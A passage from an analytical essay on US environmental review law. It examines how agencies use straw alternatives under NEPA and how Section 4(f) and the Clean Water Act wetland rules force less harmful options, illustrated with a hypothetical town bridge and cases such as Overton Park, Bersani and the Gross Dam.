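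Appeals courts were already reluctant to cancel approvals before *Seven County*. Danko and colleagues found three 2025 appeals that addressed the remedy, all decided before the ruling, and none cancelled the approval. Kavanaugh then wrote that a flawed EIS does not necessarily justify cancelling a project, at least without "reason to believe that the agency might disapprove the project" if it had added more to the EIS. WilmerHale finds that courts have since tended to leave approvals in force when the error was limited and cancelling would cause severe disruption. The 2026 act appears to make this the general rule.

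A missing alternative should often meet Kavanaugh's condition. The official would probably change her mind if she learned that she could have had an option worth 80 instead of 50, whereas another ten pages on the marsh's frogs may not change it.

The remedy also affects what the town does before anyone sues. Suppose a proper study of the old-site bridge costs $100,000 and cuts the town's chance of losing in court from 20% to 5%. If the court would cancel the approval, losing costs the town $12 million in delay and rework. If the court would leave the approval in force, losing costs only $500,000 for lawyers and a revised EIS.

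| What the court does if the town loses | Cost of losing | Expected saving from the study | Saving minus the cost of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the approval | $12 million | $1.8 million | $1.7 million |
| Leaves the approval in force | $500,000 | $75,000 | −$25,000 |

In the second case, the town saves money by leaving the option out, even though it is just as likely to lose. It also avoids the risk that the official sees the old-site bridge and prefers it.

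A town that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to build quickly. WilmerHale advises project sponsors that starting construction can strengthen their argument against cancellation. The advice is legally sound, but on the scores used earlier, no alternative beats the marsh bridge once the town has hired its contractor, so a corrected analysis would come too late to change the decision.

The argument against cancelling approvals is that judges make mistakes too. In 2003 Denver's water utility applied for a permit it needed to raise the Gross Dam, and the Army Corps of Engineers took 14 years to grant it. Environmental groups sued, and the utility began construction in 2022 while the case was pending. In October 2024 Judge Christine Arguello ruled that the Corps had violated both NEPA and the Clean Water Act. She said the utility "has only itself to blame" for going ahead (Colorado Sun, 2024).

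In April 2025 the judge cancelled the permit, partly because the Corps had eliminated alternatives without analysing them, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Save the Colorado v. Semonite* (2025). She also barred the utility from enlarging the reservoir. The utility finished the roughly $600 million project in 2026 but could not fill the extra space.

In September 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed Judge Arguello's decision in *Save the Colorado v. Graham*. She had found that the Corps defined the project's purpose too narrowly, but the appeals court held that the Corps could combine several related aims. The utility wanted more water and less dependence on the southern half of its system, which served 90% of its customers. By the time of the reversal, the utility had been under an order for about 17 months based on legal errors that, in the appeals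 court's view, the Corps had not made.

Courts can reduce this risk by cancelling only part of an approval. A judge in the bridge case could let the town finish its drawings and repair the existing approach roads, but forbid it to fill the marsh until the official has seen the missing option. The town would lose some time, but the official would still have a real choice when the analysis arrived. This is harder with a dam, where most of the money goes into a single structure.

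## What studies find about real and straw alternatives

Missing options are easier to spot than bad ones. An agency can fill its list with options that nobody would pick, explain why it rejected each one, and satisfy a judge. Researchers have been reading environmental statements since the early 1970s to find out how often the options are real and whether real ones change what gets built.

### How to recognise a straw

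A straw alternative is there to be rejected. Nobody can read the drafter's mind, so a researcher needs signs that show up in the documents. The simplest sign is an option that is worse than the preferred one on every criterion. Suppose the town's EIS gives these figures:

| Option | Minutes saved per trip | Acres of marsh filled | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane bridge through the marsh | 8 | 20 | 60 |
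| Six-lane bridge through the marsh | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Tunnel | 8 | 0 | 400 |
| Three-lane bridge on the old site | 6 | 0 | 40 |

The six-lane bridge costs more and fills more marsh than the four-lane one. It saves no extra time because the approach roads have only four lanes, so no official could have a reason to choose it, whatever her priorities.

The tunnel passes this test because it spares the marsh. But it costs $340 million more than the marsh bridge and saves 20 acres, which is $17 million an acre. So it also helps to ask what an official would have to believe to choose an option. To choose the three-lane bridge, she only has to think that 20 acres of marsh and $20 million are worth two minutes a trip.

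An option that loses on every criterion may have been included in good faith, because an agency sometimes has to study an option to learn how it compares. The loss is suspicious mainly when the agency could have predicted it.

A second sign of a straw alternative is that it fails the project's stated purpose. Doing nothing nearly always fails it but belongs in the study anyway, as the baseline. For other options, the result depends on who wrote the purpose. If the purpose is "four lanes across the river", repairing the old bridge and adding buses fails it, even if that is the town's best option. The best option can therefore show this sign as easily as the worst.

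The third sign of a straw alternative is that it first appears after the agency has settled on another option. The agency may have added it to fill out the document. But commenters also suggest good options late, so a researcher should check how much work the agency did on the late option. One with drawings and a cost estimate is more likely to be a real alternative than one with only a paragraph.

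### The Army Corps' first statements

Ortolano and Hill (1972), in *An Analysis of Environmental Statements for Corps of Engineers' Water Projects*, reviewed 234 statements, including nearly all those the Corps had finished by August 1971. They worked at Stanford under a contract with the Corps and filled in the same four-page form for each one.

The section on alternatives was typically a paragraph or two. Statements covered two alternatives on average, or three for inland flood-control and multipurpose projects. About 85% discussed building nothing, but many dismissed that option by citing the dollar value of the benefits the public would lose each year. Three or four of the flood-control statements said that the project would do no harm, so there was no basis for considering whether to build it.

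About ten statements raised the idea of moving every person and building off the flood plain. The Corps usually dismissed this as impractical or too expensive, so it looks much like the tunnel. Zoning to restrict building on the flood plain was a more serious alternative to a dam. Statements often mentioned and rejected it, sometimes because it would give the community no "sense of well-being".

Most of the statements did not discuss the environmental effects of the alternatives. One exception compared two kinds of dredge, which let readers see how the cheaper one would affect the river. The other, a bucket dredge, would have muddied the water less and needed less land for the spoil, but it cost more and the Corps rejected it.

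The Army Corps of Engineers treated an environmental effect as serious enough to change the project in only a few of the 234 environmental impact statements, and each time another agency had asked for the change.

These results cover the first 20 months of a new law, when the Corps had a huge backlog of half-planned projects and few people trained to write about them. Ortolano and Hill thought the later statements were slightly better. They also noticed that, with few exceptions, the much more thorough ones concerned projects already in litigation under NEPA. Taylor would expect this because he thought outside critics give the analysts their influence, and the reformers would expect it because they think lawsuits make documents longer. The review measured what the statements contained, not whether the thorough ones led to better decisions.

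Other early reviews came to similar conclusions. Cortner (1976), in *A Case Analysis of Policy Implementation*, reports that federal auditors found too little attention to alternatives in the six statements they examined. Reviewers elsewhere found that agencies wrote statements to justify projects when the plans were already hard to change.

### A dam on the Carmel River

Counting the options in a finished statement doesn't show how they got there. For Randolph and Ortolano (1976), in *NEPA and the Consideration of Alternatives*, the Carmel River in California was a good test, because the Corps began its study in December 1970, when NEPA was already in force. The area was short of water and the river sometimes flooded. The Corps considered its options in this order:

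| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1971 | The study plan calls a dam and reservoir the most practical solution |
| April 1973 | After comparing five dam sites, the Corps recommends concentrating on one, San Clemente |
| June 1973 | The local planning chief says publicly that the Corps is ready to recommend a dam there |
| August 1973 | The Corps sends out an environmental paper covering four dam sites and doing nothing |
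| April 1974 | A reviewer from the Corps' regional office asks for a wider range of alternatives |
| December 1974 | A public meeting hears about the dam, levees and a list of measures that need no construction |

The Corps sent the August 1973 paper to 74 organisations and people, and got 14 replies. Several respondents said the range of alternatives was too narrow and suggested flood-plain zoning or bringing in water from elsewhere. The Corps' environmental specialist passed on the flood-plain suggestion to the study manager, who, he said, "brushed off" the idea.

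The regional reviewer had more authority. After his request, the Corps designed three levee systems, none with benefits greater than its costs. The specialist admitted that he had "skimped" on studying them for that reason. The option without construction was only a list of possible measures, and a plan meant to be best for the environment wasn't ready in time for the meeting.

By the date test these were all straws, and the Corps had done little work on them, but people still took them seriously. Of the 77 who answered a survey at the meeting, 46% preferred the dam, 25% preferred the measures without construction, and 27% wanted no federal project or something else. The sample is small and self-selected, but a quarter of it preferred what was only a bare list of measures. An option can be a straw because nobody developed it, even if the idea is good.

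The Corps compared several sizes of reservoir at San Clemente, but it valued each reservoir's water at the cost of the cheapest separate reservoir that could supply the same amount. Randolph and Ortolano point out that this method always favours the largest reservoir if there are economies of scale. It gives a bigger reservoir a bigger benefit whether or not anyone needs the water. The chosen size would have raised the area's supply from about 22,200 acre-feet a year to 58,200, while a regional forecast put demand in 2000 at 23,500. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep.) A private water company was planning a dam that would have brought the supply to 34,200. So even when the options are different, feasible and fully costed, the method of comparing them can decide the result.

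The environmental review did improve the dam plan. The Corps accepted nearly everything the wildlife agencies asked for, including a fish hatchery, land for wildlife and guaranteed flows downstream.

The wider range of options is harder to credit to NEPA. The regional reviewer said NEPA's goals had influenced him, but much less directly than a separate set of federal rules for planning water projects. Those rules explicitly required a plan designed for environmental quality. Someone who saw only the lists of options from 1973 and 1974 would probably have credited NEPA.

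### Three additions at New Melones

The Corps had done most of its planning for the New Melones dam, on California's Stanislaus River, before NEPA existed. According to Randolph and Ortolano, in *Effect of NEPA on the Corps of Engineers' New Melones Project*, the final statement of 1972 spent six pages on alternatives. The basic design stayed as it was, but the Corps added three features to make up for some of the harm. For each one, the study looked at what else might have produced it:

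| Feature added | Other pressure for it |
|---|---|
| Buying land with caves, to replace ten that the lake would flood | Very little, since the Corps had known almost nothing about the caves |
| A kayaking stretch downstream, to replace some of the lost rapids | 130,000 petition signatures and letters from leading politicians |
| Protecting land along the lower river | A 1962 law, and requests from wildlife agencies going back at least as far |

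The caves are the best evidence that NEPA changed something. A caving society surveyed them for the impact statement, and without the survey the Corps would not have known what it was about to flood. The other two features might have come about anyway, perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

By the end of 1972 the Corps had spent $43 million. Cutting the reservoir from 2.4 million acre-feet to 1.1 million would have made a new tunnel useless, so the Corps was never likely to choose the smaller reservoir. California's water board, which was under no such pressure, ruled that nobody had yet shown a need for the stored water. It allowed only a partly filled reservoir until the need for water outweighed the value of the rapids. The board had learned about that need mostly from its own hearings, because the impact statement contained little about it.

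The Corps acted on 84% of the comments on an early working paper but only 40% of those on the later draft statement. That fits the view that comments do more good before a plan is settled. The early comments may also have been easier to satisfy, since commenters whose small requests had been met would use the draft to repeat their larger ones.

### The Corps marks its own work

Later, during Jimmy Carter's presidency, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers published a much more favourable count. It said that in about a third of 200 planning studies, the proposal had changed significantly to reduce environmental harm. It had also modified a third of the 500 projects it was building or about to build. Operators had adopted new procedures to protect the environment at 43% of 102 completed projects.

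That would be a big change from 1971, when only a few of 234 statements mentioned any modification. The Corps plausibly improved as it worked through the old backlog and hired biologists. But the Corps was assessing itself, and its account doesn't define a significant change. The hatchery at San Clemente might count as one, although the dam stayed the same size and in the same place.

The account also weakens the case for crediting NEPA. It describes the Corps as "actively preserving the environment" before the law existed, citing its refusal in 1969 to let a developer fill a Florida marsh for a trailer park. If the Corps was already changing because public attitudes were, some of the modifications in its survey would have happened without NEPA.

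Abandoned projects are better evidence than modified ones, because an agency can't pass off a cancellation as a small adjustment. The Corps quotes the Council on Environmental Quality as saying in 1976 that the Corps had dropped more than a dozen projects because of what its NEPA reviews revealed, not because of lawsuits. The Council oversaw NEPA, so it had some interest in crediting the reviews.

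### Options that vanish before the study begins

In *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment*, Steinemann (2001) studied assessments in the United States and concluded that agencies can overlook greener options or eliminate them informally before formal analysis starts. The options that remain often reflect a narrow objective or the agency's attachment to a project it has already proposed. Earlier strategic decisions, such as whether to solve a problem by building roads, may have had no environmental review.

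Researchers who grade finished statements can miss options that were dropped earlier. Suppose the town's engineers agree over lunch that buses will never work and that three lanes would be embarrassing. The town then compares the two four-lane bridges (worth 60 and 50) carefully and fairly. A researcher who reads the EIS will find two real options with full costs and drawings, and will give it a good grade. The dropped options, worth 80 and 70, won't affect the grade because there is no record of them.

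Jiricka-Pürrer, Bösch and Pröbstl-Haider (2018), in *Desired but Neglected*, scored 100 impact statements for Austrian projects and 71 environmental reports on plans and programmes. Their criteria included the types of alternative, how clearly the document presented them, and how it treated the option of doing nothing. They found that the comparison of alternatives often had little to do with the environment, and that documents failed to link the option of doing nothing to how the environment would develop without the project.

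In Austria the applicant largely decides which alternatives to describe, and approval does not depend on describing them thoroughly. A stronger duty may not be enough to improve the results, because the early Corps statements had similar faults under a law that courts were enforcing quite aggressively.

Jiricka-Pürrer and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of alternative that a simple count would treat as equal. A developer can vary a project's technology, size or location, or it can offer what they call a concept alternative, which questions whether the project is the right way to meet the goal. Technical alternatives can be hard to tell from mitigation, as when the same motorway is given a taller noise barrier. If the town's EIS compared the marsh bridge with three kinds of railing, its four options would include only one way to meet the goal.

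Assessments of plans should include concept alternatives, before anyone has designed a project. In Austria, these assessments partly leave alternatives to the project stage, when the applicant has already chosen the concept.

### When the proposal itself is the straw

All the tests so far check for weak options beside a serious proposal. Kaiser (2006), in *The national environmental policy act's influence on USDA forest service decision-making, 1974–1996*, considered the reverse, in which the agency opens with an extreme proposal to make the plan it really wants look moderate.

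Kaiser's study used environmental statements and assessments for Forest Service timber harvests. These documents describe the plans the agency rejected as well as the one it chose, so Kaiser could infer what the agency valued. The Forest Service chose its original proposal in 45% of the projects. It chose a different plan in the other 55%, which could mean that the process was working well or that the original proposal was a "straw-man".

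In Kaiser's model, the agency weighs the value of each plan against the risk that someone will appeal. The Forest Service decided these appeals itself, but they cost it time and could lead to court. The value of a plan to the agency is the sum of three parts:

- the chance of no appeal, times the value of the plan;
- the chance of an appeal that the agency wins, times the value of the plan minus the cost of the appeal;
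- the chance of an appeal that the agency loses, times the value of leaving the forest alone minus the cost of the appeal.

In an invented case, an agency values a large harvest at 60 points, a smaller one at 54 and leaving the forest alone at 20. It loses 10 points from each appeal, and it wins 80% of appeals.

| Plan | Chance of an appeal | Expected value to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Large harvest | 50% | 51.0 |
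| Smaller harvest | 10% | 52.3 |
| Large harvest, after first proposing a huge one | 10% | 58.2 |

If the agency can't bluff, the threat of an appeal makes it choose the smaller harvest, as NEPA's defenders would hope. But if it can make the large harvest look like a concession, it gets the plan it wanted and appears on paper to have listened to the public.

Kaiser compared the proposals with the final choices to see whether the differences were substantial or cosmetic, and concluded that NEPA had little short-run effect on the environmental benefits the forests provided. The agency controlled the process, and its decisions reflected its existing preferences.

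This is among the best evidence for the critics because it tests a specific way of gaming the process. But it covers only one agency and one kind of project, and its finding is limited to the short run, while Taylor's fisheries scientists would need years to change what an agency wants. If fear of appeals had also led managers to propose smaller harvests in the first place, comparing proposals with choices would miss that effect.

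Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, reached a much more hopeful result. They analysed impact statements for oil and gas fields in four Mountain West states and found that final decisions did substantially less environmental harm than the companies' original proposals. Most of the reduction came between the draft and the final statement, when agencies deal with public comments. This timing fits the studies in which agencies credited comments for changes. The reductions were also larger where the statement considered more alternatives.

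One possible reason for the difference from Kaiser's result is that the Forest Service both proposed and approved the harvests. An oil company has to persuade a separate agency, which has less reason to protect the original plan.

Alternatively, the oil companies may have padded their proposals, like the wind developer who asks for twice as many turbines as it wants. Ruple and Capone measured the fall from the proposal to the decision, so padding would increase it.

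The finding about the number of alternatives has a similar weakness. Suppose small, uncontroversial fields get three alternatives and have room to cut their harm by 5%, while large, disputed fields get six and have room for a 30% cut. The statements with more alternatives will show bigger reductions even if nobody reads the extra three. A longer list also may not cover a wider range of options, as the tunnel and the six-lane bridge show.

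### The missing comparison group

All of these studies look at projects that went through review, and none compares them with similar projects that didn't. As with the town's marsh, someone has to guess what would have happened otherwise.

Say a company proposes an oil field that would do 100 units of harm, and the agency approves a version that does 70. The effect of NEPA could be any of these:

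| What would have happened without NEPA | Harm without NEPA | Harm that NEPA prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds what it proposed | 100 | 30 |
| The company, with no need to pad, proposes and builds a smaller field | 80 | 10 |
| Clean-air or wildlife law forces most of the cuts anyway | 75 | 5 |
| The company, with no review to worry about, builds a bigger field | 130 | 60 |

The documents look the same in every row. Ruple and Capone addressed the third row and judged that other laws, prices and technology explained some but not all of the reduction. The second and fourth rows are harder to check because they depend on what the company would have proposed.

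NEPA applied to all federal agencies from the same day, so there was no obvious comparison group. The closest substitute in the early years may be *Agency Responses to NEPA* (Andrews, 1985), which compares the Corps with the Soil Conservation Service. Both agencies built dams and lined streams with concrete. The Corps sent detailed instructions to its field offices in 1970 and asked Congress for money and staff to carry them out. The Service said that NEPA reinforced its existing mission, and it changed little until 1972.

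Andrews found that both agencies were responding to outside political pressure. But for about two years the Service operated almost as if NEPA did not apply to it. A researcher could compare changes in its dam designs during that time with changes in the Corps' designs. The comparison would be rough, because the Corps built much larger projects and had more freedom to drop the bad ones.

### A design that could separate the three views

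The 2026 act may create a better comparison if, as the Senate committee's summary says, it exempts transport projects with a federal share below $10 million. A road with $9 million of federal money and one with $11 million are probably otherwise similar. If the defenders are right, roads just below the threshold should do more harm than those just above it. Sax would expect the roads to differ only in their paperwork. Reformers would expect those below the threshold to get built more often and sooner.

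This design can also detect the early changes that Taylor's theory predicts, since it compares what towns propose as well as what officials approve. However, towns may reduce their federal share to stay below the threshold, which would show up as a cluster of projects at $9.9 million. A road that fills a wetland also needs a federal permit, which can make NEPA apply again, so the researcher would have to choose projects that need no other federal approval. The result would apply to fairly small roads and would be weak evidence about railways or oil fields.

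NEPATEC 2.0, the collection of 120,000 documents behind Zapatka's figures for energy projects, could be used to make the first large count of straw alternatives. Software could extract the options from each draft statement, final statement and record of decision, then record when each option first appeared and whether the agency chose it. It could also flag options that are worse than the preferred one on every measure in the agency's own tables. The count would cover many more reviews than the 108 in the study of public comments.

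The collection is less useful than its size suggests. Most of the energy actions in it had categorical exclusions, so they contain no alternatives to extract. It also has no documents for projects that avoided NEPA review and no record of engineers' informal discussions. A researcher would have to add grant records, permit applications and perhaps satellite images of what the proposers built.

Researchers could also compare agencies whose new procedures differ. The Department of the Interior no longer requires a no-action alternative, while the Department of Transportation still does. Suppose the share of applications that Interior refuses or shrinks falls from 30% to 20% after the change, and the share at Transportation falls from 30% to 27% over the same period. Dropping the no-action alternative might explain the extra seven-point fall at Interior, but so might a new policy on oil leasing.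 The researchers would therefore want to check that the gap appeared when the procedures changed and not before.

An experiment would give the clearest answer. An agency that writes 400 environmental assessments a year could pick 200 by lottery and pay an independent engineer to develop one more option for each, at $20,000 per option, or $4 million in total. If officials often chose the engineer's option, that would show the proposers had been leaving out alternatives that mattered.

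If officials rarely chose the engineer's option, the lists might already have been good, or the officials might already have made up their minds. To find out which, the agency could ask a separate panel to score all the options without knowing who had drafted them. If the engineer's options usually scored lower, defenders could say that the existing process was finding the good ones. If the panel preferred the engineer's options and officials still approved the original plans, Sax would have the solid evidence he said was missing in 1973, though it would count against the reform he was criticising.

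## Laws that require the least harmful option to be chosen

NEPA allows an official to approve the original plan even after learning of a better option. But two other federal laws, one on parkland and one on wetlands, can forbid her to approve a bridge over a marsh while a less harmful crossing is available.

### How NEPA became purely procedural

The court in *Calvert Cliffs* suggested in 1971 that judges could reverse a decision that clearly gave the environment too little weight. The Supreme Court nearly ended that possibility in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980). New York City planned a tower of 160 low-income flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side, on a site it had earlier set aside for middle-income housing. Neighbours sued the federal housing department, which had approved the change, and an appeals court told the department to consider alternatives. City planners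 looked at nine other sites and found none acceptable. The department agreed, adding that moving the project would delay it by two years or more.

The appeals court then ruled that delay could not outweigh the harm of concentrating so much low-income housing in one area. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing oral argument. It said a court had nothing left to do once the department had considered the environmental consequences. Justice Thurgood Marshall, the only dissenter, thought the question was too difficult to decide so quickly.

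*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned the threat to a herd of mule deer from a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a unanimous Court that the Forest Service could lawfully have decided that the skiing was worth losing 15%, 50% or even all of the herd, provided it had studied the loss first. The Service also had to discuss ways to reduce the harm, but it did not have to adopt a plan for doing so.

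Kanatas and Smith argue in *The Heart of the Matter* that this discussion of mitigation is the more useful part of an EIS, because officials learn from it about modest changes they can realistically make. That may be true of the ski resort, but in the bridge example mitigation might mean a longer span or a replacement marsh, and an official who read about those would still not learn about the buses.

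NEPA's text gives some support to a stronger duty. Before it mentions impact statements, the law lists six environmental goals and tells the government to use "all practicable means" to pursue them. It then says that federal laws and policies "shall be interpreted and administered in accordance with" NEPA's policies, to the fullest extent possible. Bartlett, in *Is NEPA Substantive Review Extinct, or Merely Hibernating?*, notes that courts in the 1970s used this language to review the substance of decisions, most recently in 1979. He argues that the Supreme Court never properly considered it, because the Court's cases concerned the separate paragraph that requires impact statements. On his reading, the Court's broader remarks about NEPA do not bind later judges.

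The six goals conflict. One calls for using the environment without degrading it, and another for "high standards of living". A judge weighing damage to the marsh against the morning traffic queue would have to decide how much each goal counts. A court could more easily apply a narrower rule that forbids an agency to choose an option that does more environmental harm than another and is no better in any other respect. That rule would exclude the six-lane bridge through the marsh, but few other options.

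The Senate's substitute amendment to the 2026 permitting bill adds a clause to NEPA under which nothing in the law "mandates a particular outcome". If the signed act kept that clause, there is very little left to support Bartlett's reading.

### The interstate through Overton Park

Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act of 1966, which predates NEPA, covers public parks, recreation areas and wildlife refuges, as well as historic sites. The Secretary of Transportation may approve a project that uses such land only if there is no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the project includes all possible planning to minimise the harm.

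In the late 1960s, Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved a six-lane interstate through Overton Park in Memphis without giving reasons for rejecting other routes. The road would have taken 26 of the park's 342 acres and separated the zoo from the rest of the park. Volpe's lawyers argued that the word "prudent" in the statute allowed him to weigh the park against everything else, such as the cost of another route and the number of homes it would destroy.

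In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected the view that officials could choose a highway route simply by adding up the costs. Marshall, writing for the Court, observed that a route through a park will nearly always look cheaper, because the public already owns the land and nobody lives there. Officials comparing costs would therefore nearly always choose the park, and the statute protecting parks would change nothing. He held that parks must come first unless the other routes presented unique problems, or their cost or disruption reached "extraordinary magnitudes".

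The case went back to Volpe, who announced in 1973 that he could not rule out a feasible and prudent alternative. The interstate never went through the park. If only NEPA had applied, he could have approved the same road after writing a longer explanation.

Later decisions gave officials more discretion. In *Eagle Foundation v. Dole* (1987), the Seventh Circuit allowed the Secretary to reject routes around an Illinois wildlife refuge for their combined drawbacks, even if no single drawback would have been enough. Congress asked for clearer standards in 2005, and the department's 2008 rules adopted a similar approach. Under those rules, an alternative is also not prudent if it compromises the project so much that going ahead would be unreasonable "in light of its stated purpose and need". Whoever writes the purpose statement therefore has some control over a test meant to restrain them.

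The 2005 law also created an exception for minor impacts. An agency can skip the search for alternatives if the project will not harm the features that make a park worth protecting, the public has had a chance to comment, and the officials in charge of the park agree in writing. This is sensible for a road that takes a strip of grass beside a car park. But if the marsh were a town nature reserve, the officials in charge of it would work for the town, which is also the proposer. The federal official would still have to make her own finding, and 20 acres of fill would be hard to call minor. For a smaller intrusion, though, the town could itself give the consent needed to skip the search for alternatives.

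### The wetland test

Under the Clean Water Act, anyone who wants to fill a wetland generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps must apply rules written by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which bar a permit if a practicable alternative would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem without having other significant environmental drawbacks. The Corps can therefore permit only the "least environmentally damaging practicable alternative."

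An alternative is practicable if it is "available and capable of being done" after considering cost, existing technology and logistics in light of the project's overall purposes. It can cost more than the applicant's plan, and it can be on land the applicant does not own but could reasonably obtain.

The rules add two presumptions. The first applies to projects, such as a shopping centre but not a marina, that do not need to be in or beside the wetland to serve their basic purpose. For these projects, the Corps must presume that practicable sites outside the wetland exist. The second presumption is that using those sites would do less harm. The applicant has to overcome both, and under the rules the contrary must be "clearly demonstrated".

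The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Petition for Review of Agency Action* (2024), in the Gross Dam case, explains how the wetland rules differ from NEPA. NEPA requires the agency's file to contain a reasoned discussion of alternatives. Under the wetland rules, the Corps has no authority to issue the permit unless the file proves that the project is the least harmful practicable option.

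That changes who is hurt by missing information. Under NEPA, residents may lose their case because they never raised the three-lane bridge or could not afford an engineer to develop it. Under the wetland rules, an option that nobody has studied is still presumed available, so the town has to pay for the study. The residents have less of an advantage in court once the Corps has accepted the town's evidence, because they must then show that accepting it was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that the evidence was weak.

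### A site the developer could once have bought

The developer Pyramid wanted to build a shopping mall in Attleboro, Massachusetts, on a site called Sweedens Swamp. The project would have filled about 32 acres of wetland and created 36 acres of new wetland in a gravel pit. A dry site in nearby North Attleboro was on the market when Pyramid started looking in 1983, but a rival developer controlled it by the time Pyramid applied for a permit.

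The Corps was ready to issue the permit, but EPA used its separate power to veto it, reasoning that the dry site had been available when Pyramid entered the market. The Second Circuit upheld the veto by two votes to one in *Bersani v. EPA* (1988).

The majority was concerned about incentives. Suppose the swamp costs $3 million less than the dry site. If the agency judged availability on the day of the application, a developer could buy the swamp, wait for someone else to take the dry site, and save the $3 million. Judging availability from the start of the search gives the developer a reason to choose the dry site while it is still available. The same reasoning would help with the town's drawings and land purchases, since a proposer could not rule out an alternative by waiting.

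Judge George Pratt dissented because he thought the rule should have depended on the swamp rather than the developer's history. A second company that arrived after the sale could have asked to fill the same 32 acres for the same mall and faced a shorter list of alternatives, even though the wetland would be worth just as much. It can also be hard to say when a search began, particularly for a town that has talked about a new bridge for 20 years.

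Pratt is right that the rule produces odd differences between applicants. But the alternative rewards delay, and a company can delay much more easily than it can become a different company. The majority's rule seems better for a test that is supposed to affect where people decide to build.

### The bridge under three laws

Suppose the marsh is a public wildlife refuge, so all three laws apply. The highway official applies NEPA and Section 4(f), and the Corps decides on the wetland permit. A road has to cross the river somewhere, but the old bridge shows that it need not cross in the marsh, so the presumption against filling should apply. None of the other options fills any marsh or uses parkland.

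This table gives the lowest-scoring project the town could lawfully build under each law, using the official's scores:

| Purpose as the town writes it | NEPA | Section 4(f) | Wetland rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce rush-hour delay at the crossing | Marsh bridge (50) | Old-site four-lane bridge (60) | Old-site four-lane bridge (60) |
| Provide four lanes across the river | Marsh bridge (50) | Old-site four-lane bridge (60) | Old-site four-lane bridge (60) |
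| Provide four lanes without closing the crossing | Marsh bridge (50) | Marsh bridge (50) | Marsh bridge (50) |

In the first two rows, the binding laws block the marsh bridge even if the official likes it. The town's best reply would be that two years of detours make the old site impracticable or imprudent. The $40 million estimate matters more here than it did under NEPA because the result depends on it. The town also has to persuade two agencies, and the Corps has no particular interest in traffic.

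Neither law requires the town to choose the best option. The repair-and-buses option scores 80, but it spares the marsh no better than the old-site bridge, which scores 60. The town satisfies both laws once it gives up building on the marsh. The laws therefore raise the town's worst possible result by ten points, to 60, and ordinary politics decides whether it gains the other 20.

These laws don't change which option is chosen in the third row. If the agencies accept that the crossing must stay open, only the marsh bridge meets the purpose, so the town gets it after some work to reduce the harm.

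A binding test can also produce a worse decision. Suppose an engineer finds that building the new bridge slightly to one side of the old one would keep the crossing open but fill one acre of marsh. The official scores this design at 75. A bridge on the old site scores 60 but fills no marsh, so if it is practicable, the wetland rules require the Corps to refuse the better design. Drivers would face two years of detours to save one acre. The town could not satisfy the test by restoring five acres elsewhere, because avoiding harm normally comes before compensating for it.

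That is the drawback of taking away the official's discretion to balance. Whether the rule is still worthwhile depends on how she would use that discretion. She would do better without the rule if she scored every option honestly and saw the full list, but she might do better with it if she saw only the town's list or had already promised to support the bridge.

### How often the tests stop or change a project

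The Corps states in its public guidance for applicants that it denies only about 3% of permit requests nationwide, and that most of those applicants had refused to change the design, timing or location of their project. EPA vetoes are much rarer. The agency had used its veto 14 times between 1972, when Congress created the power, and early 2023.

These figures are weak evidence of how strong the test is. The Corps would refuse no permits if every applicant obeyed the rule, or if the Corps itself ignored it. The Corps' explanation suggests that some applicants change their plans to get a permit, but the agency is describing its own work. Comparing the acres applicants ask to fill with the acres the Corps allows would be more informative, though applicants could pad their requests just as an oil company might pad its proposal.

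The Corps also approves many small fills in advance under general permits, without comparing sites in each case. The general permit for roads has typically allowed up to half an acre of fill at each separate crossing of non-tidal waters. A road with 12 such crossings could therefore fill six acres without an individual search for alternatives, unless the Corps decided that the combined effect warranted one.

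Individual cases show that the test can matter. The Corps refused to permit the Connecticut expressway, which the state still wanted after its EIS. In 2002, the Tenth Circuit rejected a claim that the Utah highway had been predetermined but ruled against its wetland permit, partly because the Corps had not shown that a narrower road was impracticable. The highway opened in 2008 after a settlement and further study, so in that case the law changed the project without stopping it.

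In 1990 EPA vetoed Two Forks, a proposed dam southwest of Denver that would have held about 1.1 million acre-feet, after finding that less damaging alternatives were available. Environmentalists had suggested enlarging the existing Gross Dam as one of them. A less harmful alternative can still seem quite harmful once the worse plan is no longer under consideration, and when Denver's water utility later took up the Gross Dam idea, other groups sued to stop it.

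People remember these cases because they are striking. They prove that a binding duty sometimes defeats a determined proposer, which NEPA alone cannot do, but they don't establish how often this happens. Some of the effect must also come earlier, during planning, because a planner who draws a road around a park never has to ask anyone whether going through it would have been prudent.

### How the purpose still decides what is practicable

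The Gross Dam case shows how much the applicant can influence even a strict test. Denver's utility listed four needs, which amounted to too little water and too much dependence on the southern half of its system. The Corps combined these two problems into one purpose, to develop 18,000 acre-feet of new water a year and deliver it to the northern half.

EPA objected as early as 2003, warning that separate solutions to the two problems might do less damage and that the Corps would miss them if every option had to solve both. The conservation group Colorado Trout Unlimited had pointed to a pipeline joining the two halves. The pipeline would have reduced the imbalance without a larger dam but would not have supplied new water.

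Suppose that 20 out of 100 possible measures would supply enough water and 10 would fix the imbalance. If the two abilities are unrelated, only about two measures will do both, but there are 200 ways to pair a measure that supplies enough water with one that fixes the imbalance. A combined purpose does little damage if the agency studies these pairs, but it does a great deal if the agency first discards every measure that cannot do both alone.

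The Corps began with 303 options and reduced them in stages:

| Stage | Options left |
|---|---|
| Starting list | 303 |
| Screening for purpose, capacity and serious flaws | 42 |
| Combining water sources with storage and pipes | 34 |
| Removing the most expensive combinations | 14 |
| Comparing environmental effects | 5 |

All five options involved enlarging Gross Dam. The main option added 72,000 acre-feet of storage there. The other four added less and made up the difference with storage elsewhere or water rights bought from farmers.

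According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the three criteria taken directly from the purpose statement eliminated only 37 of the 261 options rejected at the first stage. Another 94 could not hold enough water, and 58 needed a new dam on a major river. The Corps combined measures at the second stage, but only those that had survived the first. Some of the 37 may have been the most useful options to pair with others, which the count does not show.

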